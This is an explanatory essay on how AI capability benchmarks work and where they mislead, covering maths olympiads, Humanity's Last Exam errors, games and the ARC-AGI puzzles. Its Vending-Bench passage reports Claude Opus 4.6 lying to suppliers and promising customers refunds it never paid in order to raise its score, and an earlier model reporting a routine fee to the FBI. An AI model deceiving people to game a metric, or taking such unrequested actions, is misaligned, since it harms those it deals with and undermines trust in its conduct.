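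The Mathematical Association of America uses AIME, a three-hour exam with 15 problems, to select high-school students for its national olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The exam suits AI researchers because a program can grade the answers, guessing almost never works, and new problems appear every year. But the two 2025 papers contain only 30 problems in total, so each problem is worth more than three percentage points, and nobody checks how a model reached its answer.

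The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs, which are much harder to grade. In an Epoch AI podcast, Burnham explains that two judges grade each solution using detailed guidelines, extend the guidelines when a contestant tries something unexpected, and then discuss their marks. In 2025 Google submitted its model's solutions anonymously, and the official judges graded them in the same way as the students'. The model earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, graded by three former medallists the company had chosen.

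Burnham considers the official grading a good model for future benchmarks and is surprised how little attention it got. Google's score can be compared directly with the human contestants' scores because the same people graded both by the same rules. However, the Olympiad has only six problems and takes place once a year, so it cannot be used to compare dozens of models every month.

With FrontierMath, Epoch AI tried to combine research-level mathematics with automatic grading. Its mathematicians wrote unpublished problems whose answers are numbers or other mathematical objects that a program can check and a model is very unlikely to guess. Some problems take specialists hours or days. The first three tiers contain about 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate level to that of a recent PhD graduate. When the benchmark came out in November 2024, the best models solved fewer than 2% of its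 problems.

In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to its FrontierMath benchmark. It was the hardest exam of this kind, and the best score at the time was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, according to the Chinese technology news site QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after adding it.

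### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

An exam score is reliable only if the answer key is correct, and keys are harder to check when the questions are more difficult. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full, so they offered rewards for finding errors and removed questions found to be faulty before settling on the final set in April 2025. In July, a FutureHouse audit of the exam's chemistry and biology answers still estimated that 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points, conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

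The way the organisers chose questions probably made this worse. If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that solves it correctly appears to fail, so the question passes the filter. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and that the models "failed" all of them. Those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. Expert review would remove some of them, but a small error rate among submissions can still become a large one in the finished exam.

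The organisers replied in the *Nature* article. They had students from leading American universities work through samples of 200 questions, and they estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. Their estimate for biology, chemistry and health is about 18%, or 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if a single dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. The organisers argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know a decades-old paper that the others have missed. They add that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory experience, and that some multiple-choice questions only require picking the most plausible option.

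The counting rule explains much of the difference between the two results, but even the organisers estimate that nearly one answer in six is in dispute. The point about laboratory experience also weakens their case, since they required answers that others could easily verify. Live Science's statement that human experts score around 90% in their own fields is hard to reconcile with experts disagreeing with 15.4% of the answer key.

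A team at Alibaba reviewed the whole exam and released a corrected version (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, *HLE-Verified*, 2026). They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Not all of the revised or uncertain questions had wrong answers. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scoring, and many of the uncertain questions were in fields where the team could not determine whether the answer was correct.

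One of the wrong answers concerned a method in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The question was how often the second model accepts a piece if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to always, which is the theoretical answer.

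The corrections raised scores by roughly 7 to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the seven models with published scores. GPT-5.2 went from 33.4% to 43.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first and Grok 4.1 last on both versions.

Errors in the exam's questions and answers also made the models look more overconfident than they were. The exam records how confident a model is in each answer, and in early results, models gave wrong answers with high confidence. But some of GPT-5.2's confident answers had been marked wrong when they were right. On the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues corrected, its calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28.

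Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, had an interest in the outcome, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than most competing models. A more serious concern is that Zhai and colleagues used leading models to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but this could still have shifted the answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

### Which subjects count

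Exams with broad names often cover a narrow range of subjects. Baack and colleagues list the subjects in the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

| Exam | Share of questions by subject |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, humanities and social science 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, other 9% |
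| MMLU-Pro | mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9%, engineering 8%, economics, health, psychology and business 7% each, biology 6%, philosophy 4%, computer science and history 3% each, other 8% |
| MMMU | engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17%, business 14%, art and design 11%, humanities and social science 9% |
| MMLU | science, technology, engineering and mathematics 33%, humanities 23%, social sciences 21%, other 23% |

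Baack and colleagues conclude that all five concentrate on science and technology. That is true of GPQA, which covers only three sciences, and of Humanity's Last Exam, which is 82% mathematics, science, engineering and medicine. The description fits MMLU poorly, because these subjects make up only about a third of it. The balance therefore shifted toward science and technology as developers moved from MMLU to harder exams. On Humanity's Last Exam, a model could gain up to 41 points by improving only at mathematics, but at most 9 by improving only in the humanities and social sciences.

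This way of building exams favours some subjects. Mathematical problems often have one short answer that a program can check, while an essay question on the causes of a war does not. The rules for Humanity's Last Exam exclude open-ended questions and subjective interpretation, and so leave out much of what historians, lawyers and literary scholars do. "Humanity's Last Exam" gives another reason for its emphasis on mathematics, that hard problems test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas". That may be so, but it assumes that mathematical ability in models carries over to other subjects, and an exam that is mostly mathematics cannot test that assumption.

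### What an exam score says about a person, and about a model

People rely on exams because an exam score predicts abilities that the exam does not test. Psychologists have found since the early twentieth century that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone who passes a difficult exam has usually also studied the subject for years and learned many things the exam does not cover. The main objection to using exams for AI is that these are facts about people, and a model may have read millions of exam questions and still lack abilities that every human candidate has. Researchers would therefore have to show separately that a model's exam scores predict its other abilities.

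The best-known case is the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise in most of the United States. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had passed a simulated version with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Half of the marks came from multiple-choice questions and the rest from essays and practical writing tasks.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam fits results from a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July and tend to do worse. Against a July sitting, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile. He estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among first-time test takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile among those who passed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice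 score but questioned the essay scores because the graders had not followed the official guidelines.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so its exact percentile on the bar exam matters little now, but the dispute over it shows how much such a ranking depends on which human test-takers are in the comparison. Even the correct percentile would not have shown what GPT-4 could do as a lawyer. Someone who has just passed the bar exam can normally also interview a client, notice that a document is missing, and remember the following week what the client said. The exam doesn't test these skills. This does little harm with human candidates, but a model may pass without having them, so each skill needs its own test.

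There is some evidence that models' abilities in different subjects are correlated. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) gave the text-only multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam to 29 models and analysed the answers with item response theory, a statistical method that places test takers and questions on one scale of ability and difficulty. One general factor accounted for most of the pattern, and two questions from the same subject were hardly more closely related than two from different subjects. Sharma and colleagues conclude that separate scores for subjects such as chemistry and law do not measure separate abilities. This fits Smola's finding that two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variation in MMLU scores.

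Both results concern multiple-choice exams, however. They show that a model's score on one set of exam questions predicts its score on another, but not that either score predicts how well it handles a client. Even the leading models of 2024 answered most of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam wrong, so weaker models were often guessing, and that noise could hide real differences between subjects. The general factor may also just reflect that larger and newer models are better at most things. A model trained heavily in one field might not fit the pattern.

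*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, tests the objection more directly by giving models 544 questions that people find easy, many of them with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently over repeated attempts and closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers by all 18 models.

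Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because it would be surprising for a leading model to fail them, so these failure rates are probably higher than users would see on ordinary simple tasks. But the results do show that a correlation between abilities is not enough to predict how well a model will do on a particular task. A model can be better than its rivals at both research mathematics and counting mugs, and still miscount mugs more often than its mathematical ability would suggest. Exam scores are therefore better evidence of which of two models is stronger than of what either can do.

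Burnham is more relaxed about models' mistakes. He notes that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly got one of his favourite GSM8K questions wrong, and that some models advise people to walk to the car wash to have their car cleaned. He compares such mistakes to human cognitive biases, says they are getting harder to find, and expects models to catch many of them during longer tasks. To test whether abilities rise together, he suggested on the podcast that researchers keep two very different benchmarks secret, such as one of routine office work and one of video games, and see whether models improve on both at the same time. He added that the result might still be inconclusive, because a developer could happen to train its model on something similar to one of the benchmarks.

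In the same conversation, Burnham recommends reading exam scores cautiously. A high score on GPQA Diamond means that a model can answer self-contained science questions at graduate level, and readers have to judge for themselves how much that would help a working scientist. His colleague Tom Adamczewski says that if someone had told him in 2020 that AI would reach 50% on such questions, he would have predicted far larger effects on the economy than followed.

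### Why the classic recipe stopped working

Burnham's recipe requires short, easily graded text questions that experts answer better than AI. By May 2026 he thought such questions had become too hard to find. GPQA remained useful for about two years, from the end of 2023 to the winter of 2025, partly because its creators put so much work into checking the questions. Other mathematics, science and coding tests of the same type had already stopped being useful.

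Evaluators now rely less on exams too. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which explains how the company ranks models overall, now lists GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests. HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, still counts for 10% of the ranking, while coding and office work together count for half.

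Burnham advises giving up at least one part of the recipe and keeping the rest. One option is to add pictures. His team spread out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and gave models a photograph and the instruction manual. The models had to find the step in which each part first appears. The best model scored around 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. The questions are as easy to grade as multiple-choice questions, and one person can write such a test in a week.

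A second option is to drop the requirement that experts do better than models. Researchers can set problems that no one has solved, as in Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, or tasks with no highest possible score, such as making a program run as fast as possible. Grading can still be automatic, and the test can keep measuring progress after models match human experts.

Researchers can also test AI on work that is difficult to grade. Burnham proposes entering AI in systems where people already judge each other's work, as Google did at the Olympiad. A model could submit an article to a law review or a story to a writing contest. The judges would apply their own standards, so the benchmark's creators would not need to write an answer key. Such tests would be slower and messier than an exam, but they would cover work that the subject table shows exams mostly leave out.

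The remaining option is to make the tasks longer. Burnham suggests very large software projects and is particularly interested in games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game with little visual information but a lot of strategy. A single game is short, but people get good at it by playing many in a row, and he thinks there is surprisingly little evidence on whether AI can do the same.

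## Games and puzzles as a measure of general capability

A game needs no answer key, because its rules decide who wins. It also has no fixed ceiling, since a program that beats every person can still play stronger programs. Researchers can rate players from their wins and losses, as chess federations do with the Elo system. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% against them, and each result adjusts both ratings. These properties made games a popular test of AI long before language models existed.

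### The lesson of chess

Chess had a special status because people who play it well seem clever. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that the builders of a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. Its custom chips examined around 200 million positions per second. For each position at the end of a line of play, the program added up points for features such as the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. It then chose the move that led to the best total if both sides played well. Engineers, with help from grandmasters, had picked the features and adjusted by hand how much many of them counted.

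Very little of the work on Deep Blue was useful for anything but chess. Looking ahead through possible moves was a decades-old idea, and it works only where a program can list the legal moves and judge the positions they lead to. Someone would have had to write new features for Deep Blue to play even draughts. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained in 1997 that computer chess had turned into a sport, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for races.

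DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) was a more general achievement. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one training method, by playing against itself without studying any human games. But each game needed its own training run, and the system trained on 44 million games of chess could not play Go.

### Games for language models

Language models are a different case because developers train them on text on all kinds of subjects, not mainly to play games. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess tournament between eight language models. Each model received the position and the moves so far as text, with no chess program to consult and no list of legal moves. A model that chose an illegal move had three more tries before it lost the game.

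OpenAI's o3 won Kaggle's chess tournament, beating xAI's Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, lost its four games within a few moves each because it could not find legal ones. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200, the level of a casual player. Free chess programs are far stronger. The tournament mostly showed how well a general model could follow a board through text, and Kimi K2 would not have forfeited if the software running the games had listed the legal moves. In early 2026 Kaggle added poker and Werewolf, a party game of hidden roles, which require players to bluff and to guess what others know.

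Video game results have depended even more on the harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025 with a harness that read the map from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The second result is better evidence of the model's own ability, because the harness gave it less help.

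Andon Labs, the company behind the café mentioned earlier, built Vending-Bench (2025), a game that resembles a job. A model runs a simulated vending machine for months. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, emails suppliers, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended below $500. Models misread delivery dates, forgot orders and sometimes behaved erratically. In one run Claude reported the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime. The models could see only the latest part of the record, so Andon Labs gave them notes and a searchable memory. It found that the breakdowns did not coincide with the point at which the record outgrew what the models could see.

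By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was earning about $8,000 in a revised version of Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending machine business. Andon Labs noticed that the model had promised customers refunds without paying them and had lied to suppliers to get better prices. Because the score is based on money, this behavior raised it. When Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a real shop in its office for a month in 2025, the model sold goods below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. The office customers could argue with the model in ways that the simulated customers did not.

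EBR-bench, Epoch AI's test of learning through practice, has models play a campaign of the cooperative card game *Earthborne Rangers*. The models play fairly well from the start, but by August 2026 they had shown little or no improvement with repeated play, whereas a person would normally get better. It is hard to say how much of this failure is due to the models themselves, because a model in such a test can usually learn only by managing what it keeps in its context (the text it can see at one time), and the harness affects how well it can do that.

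Models have read a great deal about chess and *Pokémon*, so good play may come partly from memory. To reduce this problem, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying et al., 2025) proposes that researchers keep giving models new games and watch how quickly they work out the rules. Newly released commercial games would serve the same purpose. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that came out after the model's training data ended. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the first *Slay the Spire* had been on sale for years, with plenty of strategy guides, and the sequel shares much of its design. A single win also doesn't show how often the model loses.

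Keeping a game secret is an alternative to using a new one. Epoch AI has a set of puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game it does not name. Models have improved on them, although Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that any developer trained on the game. This suggests that models carry over some skill from what they were trained on.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, drew on the history of game-playing programs to argue that skill at a fixed task alone shows little about a system's intelligence. A program's skill depends on what its designers built into it, which he calls priors, and on how much practice it has had, which he calls experience. With enough of either, a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system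 turns its priors and experience into skill at new tasks.

One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game *Dota 2* in 2019. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years on a version of the game with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some players found within days how to beat it reliably. A person who learns the game in a few hundred hours starts off far weaker than OpenAI Five but is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

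A test based on this definition has to control for priors and experience, because a developer could otherwise use either to get a good score. Chollet tried to limit the priors to "Core Knowledge", abilities that psychologists think people have from infancy or acquire very early, such as seeing that things are separate objects, counting small numbers and recognising simple shapes. To limit experience, he made every task different.

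This control is only approximate, because adults bring decades of seeing and handling objects to a picture puzzle, while a language model may receive the picture as rows of digits. Chollet also gives a formula for intelligence, but it uses a measure of information that nobody can calculate in general, so in practice the test has to replace the formula. Someone who wants a tax return done may care only whether the model can do it, not how many examples its developer needed to teach it.

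### A puzzle from the ARC family

Chollet published his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), with the paper. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input.

Here is an invented task of that kind. In the first example, the input has two hollow blue boxes on a black background, one of which contains a single red cell. The output is the same, except that the box with the red cell is filled with red. In the second example, the input has one hollow blue box with a green cell inside and a grey cell outside. In the output, the box is filled with green and the grey cell is unchanged.

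After the first example, the rule could be "fill any box that contains a cell with red" or "spread the colour of the cell through its box". The second example rules out the first idea, since the box turned green. It also shows that not every cell spreads, since the grey one stayed as it was. So a cell's colour fills the box it is in, and a cell outside a box doesn't change. If the new input has a large box with a yellow cell, a small box with a pink cell and a loose red cell, the solver should fill the large box with yellow and the small one with pink, and leave the red cell as it is. The solver gets credit only if every cell of the grid is right.

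Most people find this easy because they already know what "inside" means. A solver cannot look up the rule because each task has a different one.

### Three versions in seven years

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up, now maintains the benchmark and runs a yearly competition on it. It has replaced the test twice, each time after models improved.

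| Version | What the solver does | Time people need | Early AI scores | Best scores by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | works out a rule from example grids | about 30 seconds per task | 0% for GPT-3, about 20% for the best specialised program | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | the same, with rules that combine several steps | about 5 minutes per task | 0% for language models alone, under 10% for reasoning models | 95.8% |
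| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | works out the rules and the goal of a small game by playing it | a few minutes for most games | 0.1% to 0.5% | 100% with the developer's own harness, 81.2% with the standard one |

**ARC-AGI-1.** Language models did poorly on the first version for five years. Developers increased the computing power used for their models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score was still only about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version. GPT-4o scored 5%. Some of the best early results came from programs that tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations, such as "rotate" or "fill".

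In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet argued that ordinary language models retrieve and run something like a small stored program that fits the prompt, so they do badly when a task needs a program they have not stored. He guessed that o3 could combine what it knew into a new program for each task by searching through many possible chains of reasoning.

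The result had two weaknesses as evidence of cheap, general learning. The stronger setting cost about $4,560 per task at later prices, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. Chollet still considered the result a real breakthrough, but not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because o3 failed on some very easy tasks. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

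ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids of the first version but made the rules harder to infer. ARC Prize (2025) checked that at least two people had solved every task within two attempts. The winners of the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, reached 24%. In December 2026 Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI without internet access, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Three other teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize.

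*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its makers' technical report on the third version of the benchmark, questions whether such scores still measure adaptation to new tasks. It explains that a developer could get round the private test set by having a model invent tasks in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning. After millions of such tasks, little in the test is new to the model, even if it has never seen a test item.

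As evidence, the foundation cites a reasoning log from Google's Gemini 3. The model referred to the colour numbers of ARC grids correctly, although the prompt did not mention ARC or explain the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not that the material raised its score, because the numbering has been public since 2019.

A model with 76 million parameters, fewer than the GPT-2 of 2019, scored 35.69% on the 2026 competition's public leaderboard after being trained from scratch for the task (Faisal, 2026, in *ARC Prize 2026*). Inkling, a general-purpose model from July 2026, scored 36.5% on ARC Prize's own test, which uses other tasks of the same kind. Two systems can thus have nearly the same score even when one of them can do almost nothing else.

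ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go", and each has several levels that combine what the player learned earlier. The foundation rejects a game if a program that presses buttons at random can solve its levels more than once in 10,000 tries, apart from some easy opening levels.

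The score measures how many actions the model needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and for each level the foundation took a middling result among those who completed it as the human baseline. The model's score for the level is then

score = (human actions ÷ model actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 50 gets 4%. The harness stops the run at 50 actions, five times the baseline. A model that beats the baseline gets a little extra credit, which can make up for a weaker level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, so a model that clears the first three as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

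The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. The baseline was originally the second-best result among the testers. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky run could then set the standard for a whole level. The new baseline is easier to match.

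At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, but scores improved in less than six months. According to Semafor, Chollet had said that any rapid improvement would mean real progress towards AGI.

### How much of the ARC-AGI-3 score is the harness

In early July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's games. OpenAI found this strange, since the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old open problem in mathematics. After looking at the game logs, it blamed ARC Prize's testing software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model had to work the game out again each time from its past moves and short notes. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model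 produced only a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize chose its harness to compare all developers' models under the same conditions, and because it had seen how much a clever harness could add to a score. Before launch, it paid researchers to write harnesses after seeing three of the public games, then ran them on the others. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without a harness. The researchers had written strategies into their harnesses that worked only in games that happened to suit them, so a score from such a harness partly measures the researchers' intelligence.

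OpenAI's two settings, however, contain no advice about the games. They let the model remember its own thoughts, as human testers could. In September, ARC Prize accepted part of the argument and began publishing two scores for each model, one with ARC Prize's standard harness and one with the developer's memory features.

GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run with OpenAI's features was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. That is still a large increase in two months.

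By early December, the leading models ranked in opposite orders on the two harnesses. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness. With OpenAI's own features, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Neither ranking is the true one, because the standard harness tests how well models cope with minimal memory, while the developers' harnesses are closer to what customers use.

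ARC Prize had expected models that solved a game to need many more actions than people. Astra, with OpenAI's features, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize concluded that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as a person. Astra's efficiency may come from its notes, where it recorded the state of each game in a compact shorthand of its own, including where its character stood, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. It planned its moves from these notes.

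Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small have similar scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 83.9% and 81.7% respectively. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to find out the rules by acting, they score 72.44% and 2.55%. ARC Prize's list does not show which harness produced these figures, so memory features may explain some of the gap. Even so, a good score on ARC-AGI-2 was a poor guide to how a model would do on ARC-AGI-3.

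ARC Prize does not call Astra's result proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is messier. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Most people find coming up with new ideas hard too, so the next version may move away from Chollet's principle that the tasks should be easy for people.

### Puzzles that were supposed to need understanding

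Before ARC-AGI, Hector Levesque and colleagues created another puzzle that they expected to resist shortcuts. They proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 as a better test of machine thinking than conversation, in which a program can change the subject or make jokes. In their best-known example, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so Levesque thought a program would need common sense about objects and containers.

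In a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best program got 58% of the questions right, where guessing would have given about 45%. By 2019, language models that had been further trained on similar sentences scored about 90%, close to human performance. Those models could not hold a sensible conversation for long or plan an errand. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including two people who had proposed the test, concluded that the models had beaten it without acquiring the common sense it was meant to require. Large amounts of text contain statistical patterns about things like trophies and suitcases, and a model can use these patterns without being able to reason about objects in other situations.

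Trick questions are meant to exploit the same reliance on familiar patterns. SimpleBench, released in 2024, has more than 200 multiple-choice questions that need only school-level knowledge. One published example describes someone putting ice cubes into a hot frying pan minute by minute, gives numbers that a reader might add up, and asks how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end. The answer is none, because they melt. Nine people averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models of the time, scored 41.7%.

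By May 2026 models had come close to that human average, according to Epoch AI. The rise is good evidence that models have become harder to fool with misleading details. But the average comes from only nine people, and people read more carefully when they know they are taking a test of trick questions than they do at work. A low score on such a test also never meant that a model was useless for ordinary tasks, where trick questions are rare.

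### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the new "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did not really reason. They used four old puzzles that could be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

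The models had to write out every move. The reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on easy versions of the puzzles, but they did better on medium ones. Both kinds failed completely on hard versions. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steeply at around eight discs and reached zero at ten. Giving the models the solution method made almost no difference, which Shojaee and colleagues found especially revealing because following known steps does not require discovering them.

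Within days Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with the help of Claude Opus and later described as a joke that had got out of hand. He made three objections:

- Models have a limit on how much text they can produce, and some said in their answers that they were stopping because the list of moves was too long.
- The Apple team had included versions of a river-crossing puzzle with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Nobody can solve these, but the models' answers counted as failures.
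- When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen discs, they wrote a correct one.

On the first objection, output limits can account for the Tower of Hanoi failures at fifteen discs but not for those at ten. The ten-disc solution has 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens if each move takes about ten, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could produce 64,000. The second objection is right, and it invalidates the harder river-crossing results. The third shows that the models knew the method, but they may have recalled the program from their training data, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

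In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested models on the two disputed puzzles. When given only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs of people. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight discs, even when they could work through the puzzle in stages. The original study was therefore wrong about river crossings but partly right about the Tower of Hanoi.

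Whether the remaining failure was a failure of reasoning depends on what counts as reasoning. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It then gets all 127 moves of the seven-disc puzzle right in 88% of attempts, but all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle in only 36%. A steep fall in the score can therefore come from accumulated slips, without any change in how the model approaches the puzzle. People would make such slips too, and most would use paper or write a program. But someone who understands the method can usually notice and correct a slip, and the models of 2025 often did not.

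### What a new game says about office work

Games and puzzles test several things that written exams leave out. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover the goal, choose experiments, remember the results and change plans when something unexpected happens. Vending-Bench adds months of small decisions whose effects build up, and *Earthborne Rangers* lets the player learn from earlier attempts. Employees do all of these things, and a new employee in particular spends weeks finding out what the job is.

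The objection is that office work is very unlike a game played on a grid of coloured cells. In a game, the program reports at once that a level is complete, the same action always has the same effect, and a player needs no special knowledge. An accountant may wait months to learn that a decision was wrong, deals with people who change their minds, and relies on knowledge of tax law built up over years. Chollet's test deliberately excludes such knowledge, so it leaves out much of what makes someone good at the job. GPT-5.6 Sol solved an open problem in mathematics when it could barely play the games, which suggests that poor results on the games predict little about work that relies on knowledge.

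GPT-6 Astra is a test of the opposite case, a model that suddenly became very good at new games. TNW compared its results on other benchmarks with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index at the time. Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks, but about 80 points lower on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and it did worse at customer support for banks. If skill at unfamiliar games carried over strongly to office work, all of these scores should have risen.

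The gain in long knowledge tasks fits the idea that memory and planning carry over to some kinds of work, but one model is not enough to settle the question. The changes could also come from other differences between the two models, since OpenAI changed much more than their ability to play games. A better test would be to compare many models that do equally well on exams but differ on ARC-AGI-3, and check whether those with higher ARC-AGI-3 scores also do better on long office tasks.

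## Does the score support the claim made from it?

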